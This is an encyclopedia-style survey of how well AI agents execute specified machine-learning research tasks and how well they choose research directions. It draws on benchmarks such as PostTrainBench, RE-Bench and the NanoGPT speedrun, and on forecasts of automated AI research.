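# AI agents in machine-learning research: execution of specified tasks and choice of research directions

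## What execution and the choice of direction mean in machine-learning research

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Research in it is mostly empirical. Someone has an idea for a better way to train or test a model, writes the code, runs it and examines the results. AI systems now do a good deal of that work. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal. Whether such gaps exist generally, and how much they matter, is in dispute.

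Researchers expected this kind of split before agents worked well. Those interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by the research institute Epoch AI, agreed unanimously that automation over the next five years would centre on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Later sources have divided the work in slightly different places. Anthropic separates engineering from research, *TastyBench* separates engineering from "non-engineering", and others distinguish implementation from "research taste".

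Execution here means carrying out a research step that someone has already specified, such as writing code, debugging it or running an experiment. Research judgment means deciding which problem, approach or experiment to pursue, what a result shows, and when to stop. The choice of direction is the part of research judgment that covers which problem and approach to pursue.

### Agents and scaffolds

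An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. It can edit a file, run a command, start a training job on a GPU (the kind of processor used to train models), and use the output to choose its next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) uses "research agent" to mean the model and scaffold together, which is sensible because a scaffold can contain research decisions. In some of the paper's scaffolds, each candidate training script is a node in a tree. At each step, the software picks either a random crashed script for the model to repair or the fastest script so far for the model to improve, with a cap on the number of repairs. People set these rules in advance, so the model writes the code but doesn't choose which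 scripts get another try.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) left far more decisions to the models. The company gave two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, text files containing the rules, the goal and a running log. The agents then decided what to run for about two weeks, with around 100 human interventions.

### The decisions in a project

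*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists seven stages of an empirical project in order: survey, design, data and environment, code, execution, analysis and writing. The working sessions collected for the paper from researchers' own projects follow this order less strictly, with people returning to the literature after an experiment or adding experiments while they write the paper. In *How I think about my research process*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda instead divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses, and compressing and refining the findings. Because exploration comes before hypothesis testing in his account, there may be no definite task to hand over for execution during part of the project.

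The stages don't determine who decides what, so it helps to list the decisions separately, with an example. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants try to write the script that most quickly trains a language model of 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs to a validation loss (error on held-out web text) of 3.28. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how students reached 81.2 seconds that May, after dozens of failed experiments that the list of records does not show.

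| Decision | What it looks like in the speedrun | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Is faster training of a small model worth working on at all? | Research judgment: choice of direction |
| Approach | Change the optimizer, the attention mechanism or the batch size? | Research judgment: choice of direction |
| Experiment | Which variants to run, against what control, with how many random seeds? | Research judgment |
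| Implementation | Write the change, fix the crash, launch the run | Execution |
| Interpretation | Is a gain of 20 training steps real, or luck with the seed? | Research judgment |
| Continue or stop | Retune the learning rate and try again, or drop the idea? | Research judgment |

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

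The experiment row causes the most confusion, because designing an experiment lies between choosing a direction and writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses software that separates design from code by having one agent describe experiments and another implement them. In the sample problem, which the describing agent had no part in choosing, that agent has to select 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from a pool of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them gets the lowest average loss.

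The sample experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, but the pool holds only about 12 million tokens of Zulu. The description therefore specifies that the Zulu text is repeated until its share is full, which takes more than four passes. Whether that much repetition hurts the model is a research question, and a programmer given only the words "balanced baseline" would have had to answer it without noticing.

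Jaffe and Sherburn's rules keep execution separate from the choice of direction. A monitoring model rejects descriptions that contain code or dictate file structure, as well as descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. The coding agent may report the bugs it fixed but may not explain the results or suggest next steps.

Experimental design requires judgment because researchers must choose experiments before they know the results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes taste as judging which experiments are worth running at that stage. It is much easier to pick out the good experiment in a finished paper, where the results are known.

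Executing a specified task also involves choices that are easy to miss. Lin and colleagues describe two attempts to repair a broken training run. Both got training working again, with a nonzero loss and parameters that updated. One attempt passed all 20 items on the checklist. The other passed only 16 because it had changed the coordinate handling, labels and losses required by the project's reference paper, so it was no longer running the same method.

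Some of what looks like weak execution is a failure to find the full specification. In a real project, much of the specification is in earlier decisions and half-finished files, so an agent can do everything in the latest request and still miss requirements. Across the 75 tasks in *ARE-bench*, three models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3) each fully passed about 69% when the checks covered only the requested deliverables and general norms. When the checks also covered requirements from the project's history, materials and workspace, the pass rates fell to between 28% and 40%.

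The decision to continue or stop is easy to overlook because it leaves little record. An agent can propose a change to a training script in moments, but testing it may take hours or days of GPU time, so most proposals never get a full run. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a separate model that ranks the candidates by promise before the agent tests any. Agents using the best version of this model took about 15 hours to reach the performance that unguided agents reached in 24.

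Agents can also stop a run or drop an idea too early, and a list of results won't show this. Prime Intellect found that Codex sometimes stopped training runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, which is often when the loss improves noticeably. The agents also sometimes tested new optimizers without first retuning basic settings. Prime Intellect isn't convinced that every idea the agents dropped on such evidence deserved to be dropped.

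### One problem at three levels of specification

Take the speedrun again, and suppose that someone hands it to an agent.

An agent might be told to make a specific change, such as lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, which was the main change in one real speed record. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark from tasks like this. Each task starts from one record's script and can include a hint about the next record's improvement, in the form of pseudocode, a prose description or a miniature paper. The agent has to turn the hint into working code that runs as fast as the human version. Such tasks can be hard, but someone else has already had the idea and knows that it works.

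Some tasks set a numerical goal and let the agent choose how to reach it. Zhao and colleagues also run their tasks without hints, giving the agent the old script and leaving it to find ways to make it faster. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives the full instruction for a closely related task, which is to minimise the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, starting from a script that needs 3,325. The agent may modify only one file and may not change the dataset, the batch size or the model's architecture. An evaluation script returns the score.

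The people who wrote that instruction chose the problem, the metric and the limits of the search. Within those limits, the agent still picks an approach, designs experiments and decides when to drop them. An agent working on a task with a fixed metric therefore uses judgment and makes part of the choice of direction, as well as executing the task.

One research task is to explain why a change works. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of nine agents that improved the training of a similar small model under a 300-second limit. One accepted change halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, and lowered the error by about 0.009 bits per byte. An analyst agent classified the change as "throughput", because smaller batches allow about twice as many updates in the time available.

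That label is a hypothesis. Someone could test it by running the small batch and stopping at the old number of updates. But the model would then train on half as much text, which could itself explain a worse result. Designing a better comparison takes thought, as does deciding whether an explanation that holds for this model must also hold for one a thousand times larger before it counts, and an evaluation script can't do either.

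A good score doesn't show which parts of a recipe helped. When Prime Intellect had its agents remove components one at a time from Claude's best recipe and resweep some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components had been making the recipe worse even while the agents were beating human records.

The first two cases are specified tasks because the goal and the measure of success come with the assignment. Explaining why a class of changes helps is an open-ended project because the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. Researchers also use "open-ended" more loosely. Anthropic, for example, uses it for a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so it was a specified task with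 a wide choice of method.

Most benchmarks use relatively well-specified tasks because someone has to grade the results. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* acknowledges that its tasks have clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering.

### How the scores work

A raw result such as "8.5 minutes" means little without something to compare it to, and results on different tasks come in different units. The usual remedy is a normalised score, which puts a simple baseline at 0 and a human expert at 1:

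normalised score = (agent's result − baseline) / (expert's result − baseline)

The formula works whether high or low numbers are better, because the signs cancel. A score above 1 means that the agent beat the expert, and a score below 0 means that it did worse than the baseline. (Jaffe and Sherburn count scores below 0 as 0 when they average.)

The fraction of the gap closed uses the same calculation, but with the best known human solution instead of the expert. Zhao and colleagues apply it to one record at a time. Their "fraction of speedup recovered" divides the time the agent saved by the time the next human record saved.

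Suppose a script takes 10 minutes, an expert cuts that to 8, and the best published human solution takes 5. An agent that reaches 8.5 minutes has a normalised score of (10 − 8.5) / (10 − 8) = 0.75 and has closed (10 − 8.5) / (10 − 5) = 0.30 of the gap to the best human solution. If the starting script took 20 minutes instead, the same 8.5-minute result would give 0.96 and 0.77, so the weaker baseline would make the agent look better on both measures.

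The upper end of the scale can be something other than a human result. In Anthropic's supervision project, 0 was the weak supervisor's own performance and 1 was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A fraction computed inside the original setup can't measure that.

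These scores also don't measure how an agent got its gain. METR sorted the speedrun records by how non-obvious the idea was, from library upgrades and tuning to new research, and found that the shallow and moderate contributions together accounted for roughly 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. One researcher did the sorting with an AI assistant's help, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. Still, an agent could score very well on a task like this by tuning and borrowing existing ideas, without having a new one.

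### Two gaps with similar names

The execution–judgment gap is the claim that agents' research judgment lags behind their execution. Testing it requires measuring both abilities, or holding one steady while the other varies.

The ideation–execution gap is the drop from the score reviewers give a proposal to the score they give the finished project. A proposal that scores 6 out of 10 and becomes a project that scores 4.5 has a gap of 1.5. The gap is a property of the idea, whether a person or a model proposed it. Kanke recounts two findings that make the measure relevant to language models. Reviewers who did not know the source rated model-written ideas as more novel than those of expert researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

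People executed the proposals in that comparison, so the fall can't show whether an agent writes good code. It does bear on an agent's judgment, but also on the judgment of the reviewers who had rated the proposals so highly.

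## Three views of the gap

Researchers disagree about what causes the execution–judgment gap and how long it will last. Some think the gap is real and will hold back the automation of AI research. Others think agents still fail mainly at execution, or that short budgets, weak scaffolds and test design make their judgment look worse than it is. A third group accepts that agents have been poor at choosing experiments but expects them to catch up soon.

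People can agree with parts of more than one of these positions, and some of the most useful evidence comes from researchers who don't commit to any. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, measured fast improvement in experiment design but call their projections from it "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

### The gap is real and limits automation

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses". Hill-climbing means making a change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating. It suits the NanoGPT speedrun because every change can be scored by training time. The team thinks agents also can't use it to decide what evidence would settle a question, or to recognise that an approach has failed and start over.

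Suppose an agent has spent two days on a method that barely beats the baseline. If it drops the method, it has no result, and nothing measurable will improve until a replacement works, which may never happen. An agent that follows the score will therefore keep adjusting the old method, even though a good researcher would sometimes start over before there are results to justify it.

The team's evidence comes from shadow evaluations, in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. AI reviewers that the agents consulted during the work raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. They rarely handed the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, although they could have.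 Working unattended for a long time doesn't seem to be the obstacle in itself, since a similar agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had already built and shipped an iOS app.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents are weakest at interpreting results and deciding whether to continue, and less weak at picking a first direction. The experts found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Problems began when those hypotheses failed. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the experts, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

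Practice inside the companies is consistent with this view. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four frontier labs that found no sign that any lab let agents set its research agenda or budget. This doesn't prove the view, because a lab might keep those decisions with people for other reasons, such as accountability.

Kirgis and colleagues call their evidence early and disclose a possible bias. Some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will soon produce runaway superintelligence. The coauthors also disagree about what held the agent back. Some blame a lack of creativity, others faulty reasoning, and others "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent stuck with an early belief after the evidence had turned against it. The cause matters for the forecast because the next model seems more likely to avoid ordinary reasoning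 errors than to gain a missing capacity for original thought.

### Execution or the test is to blame

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) state the execution side most directly in *ResearchGym*. They removed the new method from each of five published papers and had agents try to beat the older methods that remained. The agents mostly failed, possibly because they had too little time and money, didn't know what to try, or had a poor scaffold.

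To test whether the agents lacked the right idea, the researchers gave some of them a short description of the missing method. They reasoned that if this hint helped a lot, the agents had been choosing bad hypotheses, and if it helped little, the agents couldn't carry out a good one. Results with GPT-5 stayed poor even with the hint, so the researchers concluded that execution was "a stronger bottleneck over ideation".

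Garikaparthi and colleagues don't blame the budget or the scaffold, however, because extra time and money didn't help and other scaffolds running other models hit similar bottlenecks. They also found that the agents kept proposing minor variations on a single approach, which is a weakness of judgment. They therefore see execution as the tighter limit for these agents, but they don't claim that the agents' judgment was fine.

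Part of the argument that scaffolds and test design cause the gap comes from the shadow-evaluation project itself. Before seeing any results, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, and two-thirds said that scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. Evaluators worry about "scaffold overhang", in which a broken tool or a missing instruction hides an ability the model has.

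There were grounds for that worry here. A bug in the scaffold forced 14 session resets in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The agents had six days, while the original authors had spent much longer and used far more GPU time. The task also required a paper, so an agent that correctly judged that it had nothing worth publishing would still have had to write one. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed one agent towards a negative-results paper.

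They can answer most of these objections. Both agents used less than half of their budgets for model calls, and the run with five resets failed in much the same way as the run with 14. Repeating one project with a different model, in that model's own scaffold, produced similar failures. The objection that the agents could not abstain is harder to answer, because every run had to end in a paper.

The two groups may both be right about the agents they tested, since poor judgment is easier to see once an agent can finish the work. The *ResearchGym* hint runs used GPT-5, a 2025 model, and in one run the agent's training data generator never produced any data. By mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 could do all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

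### The gap is closing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, treats research taste as an ability that improves as models become more capable. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence, defined as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The December 2025 version puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters now expect AI research to speed up less before then.

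After that point, the forecast depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. The group argues that a "taste-only singularity" is possible. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, and that progress yields a more capable model, which has better taste. If the loop is strong enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even if nothing else improves.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main relevant measurement is a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs. On their benchmark, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. It has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. Kokotajlo assumed about 8 points per doubling in his own parameters.

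Substituting 4.6 for 8 in the AI Futures model raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the calculation assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate as experiment design. Anyone who thinks the gap limits automation would reject that assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the compute needed to reach a given score has recently fallen faster, while the models' final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months.

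A second calculation in the same paper shows how much the fast forecasts depend on removing people altogether. It starts from an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI can keep speeding up algorithmic progress on its own if research effort responds strongly enough to capability. The threshold for this response is 0.154 per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the response at about 0.09 and left research taste for later work.

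Jaffe and Sherburn add taste to the model. One doubling per 4.6 points means that effective experimental compute grows by

ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per ECI point,

and this growth counts in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If AI runs the whole lab, progress becomes self-sustaining when the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3, so the condition holds over most of their range. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, it holds only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A lab that kept paying people because agents chose directions badly could therefore miss the self-sustaining stage, however good its agents were at designing experiments.

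*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, predicts that once AI automates taste, compute will be the only remaining limit on research. It relies on a measure on which Claude Mythos reached 60%. The post interprets a score of 50% as meaning that a human researcher's taste is no better than the AI's. This is weak evidence for a claim about research in general.

*Research is exploration* gives a reason to expect slower progress. It describes taste as knowledge that researchers build up from experiments, directly or through textbooks and other people. This knowledge becomes less useful as the field moves into conditions that the old experiments didn't cover, so a model could choose well among today's experiments and badly among next year's. But the same argument implies that the number of experiments matters a lot, and agents can run many of them. The gap may therefore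 close more slowly, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to stay open.

### What each view predicts

The holders of these views haven't published predictions for a common set of tests, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Test | The gap limits automation | Execution or the test is to blame | The gap is closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry out model-proposed ideas | The ideas look good at first but lose ground once results come in | The ideas hold up, because skilled people are doing the work | Ideas from newer models lose less ground than ideas from older ones |
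| Agents receive the right idea | A clear gain, but agents still handle setbacks badly | Little gain | The gain eventually shrinks as models find good ideas themselves |
| A fixed agent implements the experiments that models design | Models trail experts, especially without a score to follow | Models come close to experts, and so do older models | Each generation does better, until models pass the experts |
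| Agents run whole open-ended projects | Good engineering and weak research, even with more time | Large gains from a better scaffold, more time or a fairer test | Large gains from a newer model in the same scaffold |

Having people carry out the agents' ideas is a weak test of Kirgis and colleagues' position, because their experts liked the agents' first hypotheses. People who are free to redesign a failing experiment also supply the judgment that the agent is supposed to lack. A large fall in quality would count most against the view that execution is to blame.

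The hint test is more informative when the hint helps than when it doesn't. If the hint produces a large gain, the agent probably lacked the idea. No gain means that execution was a limit on that task, but the agent's own idea may also have been bad, because an agent that can't get a complicated model to run gains nothing from being told to build one. As agents get better at engineering, hints could become more useful for a while, before better judgment makes them unnecessary.

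Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model the same strong coding agent. An expert still matched the final score of OpenAI's older o1 model with only about 7% of the compute o1 used. Weak coding can't explain that result, so o1 was worse than the expert at designing experiments for these tasks. Newer models closed this gap, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert under the same setup.

Kirgis and colleagues changed both the model and the scaffold in their repeat run on whole projects, though changing only one would have made a cleaner comparison. The failures were similar, so a single faulty scaffold is a less likely explanation. Both models date from the same year, however, so the run provides little evidence about whether the gap is closing.

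### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about what counts as judgment. Kirgis and colleagues list five kinds of failure, and two of them, poor awareness of resources and drifting away from instructions, look more like unreliable execution. For example, forgetting a page limit isn't a sign of bad research taste. These failures can still cause bad research decisions. An agent that doesn't know how much it can do in 100 hours may abandon a good approach after one small experiment. This looks like poor judgment from the outside, but better memory or a better scaffold might fix it.

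The views also differ on whether experiment design is a good guide to the rest of research judgment. The fast forecasts depend on progress on fixed problems carrying over to choosing problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test. If problem choice improves much more slowly, agents could design experiments better than experts do and still need people to tell them what to study.

Another dispute is whether judgment can be turned into a score for training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward and improve agents quickly. That would make open-ended research much more like a task with a metric and weaken the team's own argument about hill-climbing. The reviewers in their study kept rejecting the weak drafts, but both final papers were bad, so the team couldn't tell whether the reviewers were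 recognising quality or would have rejected anything.

Finally, faster AI development may not need much open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier work depends on it and how much consists of improving results on well-specified objectives. If most frontier work is the second kind, the gap could be real and lasting without slowing the labs much.

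## How well agents do on tasks with a fixed metric

Agents now match or beat strong human results on many tasks where someone else has chosen the goal and the measure of success. In 2024 they did so only occasionally. Results still vary widely between models.

### The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Agents earn medals based on how their scores compare with the human leaderboard. At first, the best agent (o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE) earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that more advanced scaffolds had raised this to as much as 47% by 2025.

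In METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, human experts and AI agents worked on the same seven research-engineering problems under equal time limits. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

METR found that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these solutions were no better than the one the agents had started from, but a few were excellent. On a task to speed up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU), o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each beat all nine experts. Trying many solutions quickly works well when time is short, but the experts made better use of longer time limits. METR has since combined RE-Bench with other tasks to estimate the length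 of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take humans.

OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, comes closest to testing execution alone. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers using the question, the method and most of the experimental design from each paper, but not the original code. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about 21% of the available credit.

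These first results all come from models that are now one to two years old. They are mainly useful as a baseline for the much higher scores that followed.

### Training a small model to do better

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions and answers questions. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one H100 GPU to raise a small base model's score on one benchmark, such as a test of competition mathematics or coding. Rank and colleagues use four base models and seven benchmarks, and give the agent no starter code, training data or strategy.

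In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and their official post-trained versions averaged 51.1%.

The average is easier to interpret than it looks. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score).

Multiplying that by the agent's gain over the base model gives the fraction of the gap that the agent closed on that benchmark. The overall figures therefore give the plain mean of seven such fractions:

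(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 0.36.

The agent closed about 36% of the gap on average, with a high of 89% on function calling (writing correct calls to software tools) and a low of 9% on creative writing.

Even 36% is less impressive than it seems. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raise their average to 18.1%, which closes 24% of the gap. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

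Agents could still beat the official models on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had used far more compute, but it was building a general-purpose model, while the agent could give up other abilities to raise one score.

Although the agents were free to choose a method, all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers, and they always did so after fine-tuning. Some agents wrote as many as ten versions of a training script but mostly changed the data and settings. Many stopped well before the ten hours were up.

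Later models got much closer to the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score from 4.5 to 36.5, compared with 44.8 for the official version. That closes about 79% of the gap, although a result for one base model isn't directly comparable with the March average over four.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, tested whether a model can learn to do this work better. They collected 350 records of complete training projects, keeping only those in which the agent had closed more than half the gap to the official model. Fine-tuning the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on all of them raised its PostTrainBench score from 36.6 to 45.6. Leaving out the messages connected to poor decisions raised the score to 48.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the examples of successful projects, and less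 from screening the decisions in them. GLM-5.3 itself had judged which decisions were poor, so the screening didn't need a stronger model. The result suggests that training can improve at least the kind of judgment this benchmark requires.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the speedrun that is scored by training steps instead of time. In about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 2,950. The human record to beat was 2,990.

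These agents could read other contestants' submissions and depended on them. An important part of Claude's best recipe came from a public proposal that Claude found only after people had restarted the agent. In separate runs, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

The company removed internet access for a larger experiment that August. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each run starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then the best human claim was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human claim. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Kimi K3 52%. GPT-5.5, one of the two models from the May experiment, closed only 8% without access to other people's ideas.

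Small differences in this ranking mean little. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold were about 54 steps apart after a day, or 8% of the whole gap, while Opus 5 and Kimi K3 finished only 10 steps apart. Prime Intellect also continued only each model's most promising run, for different lengths of time. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's 2.9 days. Both models still led when the company compared the models at equal budgets.

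The models mostly found the same ideas, so ideas don't explain the differences in their scores. The better models ran more careful experiments. They repeated borderline results with more random seeds, returned to failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. The weaker models dropped whole families of methods after a single run. Bugs in its own code twice led Grok 4.5 to misjudge a useful technique and abandon it.

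None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or a product of the speedrun. METR adds that the relevant ideas may already be in a model's training data, and that methods that work for a model with 124 million parameters may not work for one with 100 billion.

### What the tasks fix and what they leave open

| | PostTrainBench | The August speedrun |
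|---|---|---|
| Goal | The highest score for one base model on one benchmark | The fewest training steps to a loss of 3.28 |
| Fixed | Base model, target benchmark, scoring code, one H100, ten hours | Model architecture, dataset, eight H200s, the eight seeds and the test for claiming a record |
| Ruled out | Training on the test questions, submitting another model | Using the internet |
| Left to the agent | Training data, training method, settings, how to divide the ten hours | Optimizer (the rule for updating the model), its settings, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule |
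| Experimental judgment | Which recipe to try next, when to stop | Which variants to test, how many seeds to spend on each, when to drop an idea |

PostTrainBench gives the agent more choice of direction, because finding or making suitable data can matter more than any training setting. The speedrun restricts the approach more but requires more judgment about evidence, since most improvements are small enough to be confused with luck. In both, the agent can tell from the score whether its choices worked.

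Anthropic's training-code task is much more narrowly specified. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on CPUs only and has to make it run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This is strong evidence of progress in execution, but the speed-up is measured against the starting code, so some of the 52-fold gain may reflect how slow that code was. The task also does not test whether Claude can decide what is worth training.

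### Building whole systems

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal et al., 2026) gives agents six much larger tasks: train a language model from scratch, prepare a model for later reinforcement learning, train a coding agent by reinforcement learning, write the software that serves a large model to users, build a coding scaffold, and schedule 28 models on a GPU cluster. Agents start from minimal code, have no internet access and get four to twelve hours. The benchmark compares their systems with established human-built ones on the same hardware.

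Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, beat the human baseline on five of six tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, a reinforcement-learning task. Zhou and colleagues divide each score by the human baseline's (inverting the ratio where a lower score is better) and average the six results. Opus 5.5 scores 1.25 on this index, and the other ten combinations of model and scaffold average 0.60.

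Two tasks account for most of the margin. Opus 5.5's ratio was 1.82 for preparing a model for reinforcement learning and 1.41 for the serving software, but averaged 1.07 on the other four tasks. The human results come from published systems and recipes, so the index doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would compare with an expert who had the same twelve hours to work towards the same target.

The preparation task shows that a task with a fixed metric can still require a lot of judgment. Agents had about 700 billion tokens of training text, far more than they could use, and didn't know which benchmarks would decide the score. Opus 5.5 took 97% of its tokens from datasets of step-by-step reasoning and reached an accuracy of 0.319, against 0.175 for the human recipe. Five agents did worse than an equal mixture of all the datasets would have done, and four left the model worse than if they had skipped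 the preparation. All five had trained on very little text. Their code produced valid models, so much of the failure probably came from how they chose data and used their time.

Other failures were clearly in execution. Six of the 11 agents produced serving software that scored zero. Scores also depended on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 scored 0.66 on the index in Claude Code but 0.37 in Codex.

### When every part has to work

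The main evidence that agents do not execute specified tasks well comes from *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a set of 461 tasks built from 51 published AI papers. An agent receives a research question and incomplete code, then has to form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, and analyse the results. Agents scored between 20% and 35% on individual parts, such as the design or the correctness of the code, but produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5% of the time.

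Kon and colleagues' conference paper dates from 2026, but they first released it in May 2025, so the models they tested are no newer than that. Their results don't measure how well models from late 2026 would do.

The gap between 20–35% and 0.5% also needn't mean that combining the parts is a separate difficulty. If an experiment had four independent parts and an agent got each right 27% of the time, all four would succeed in

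0.27⁴ ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5% of attempts. At 90% per part, the same calculation gives 66%. Real parts aren't independent, and the partial scores aren't success rates, but the example shows how moderate progress on each step could turn near-total failure into frequent success. That would fit with Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents completed all the engineering in two research projects in 2026.

### Cost compared with human experts

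Whether an agent was worth the money depends on the cost of its failed trials as well as its score. Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment in March 2026 is a favourable case. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, his agent tried about 700 changes to a training script over two days and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by about 11%. Most of the changes didn't help, but each trial took about five minutes on one GPU, so the failures cost little.

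Such cases are hard to generalise from. METR (2026) notes that people report successes more often than failures, and that it is hard to judge how much human effort an agent's contribution would have taken. With its "expenditure horizon", METR tries to make this comparison in dollars by finding the point at which agents become more expensive than people.

METR ran six agents on the version of the speedrun that counts training time. Each agent had up to five days and a limit of $10,000, including GPU costs, and METR compared the agents with an estimate of human costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results "underwhelming", but adds that the newest models could do better.

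Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, explains results like this in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) by arguing that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Spending on agents therefore brings quick gains and then very little, while spending on people keeps producing results for longer. The experts in RE-Bench showed the same advantage when they had more time, and in PostTrainBench Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours.

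Fable 5's speedrun only partly fits this pattern. Fable 5 cut 280 steps from the recipe on the first day and another 284 over the next week or so. Its progress slowed sharply, but it was still finding improvements long after the point where Opus 4.5 had levelled off on PostTrainBench.

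## Research competitions that require a new method

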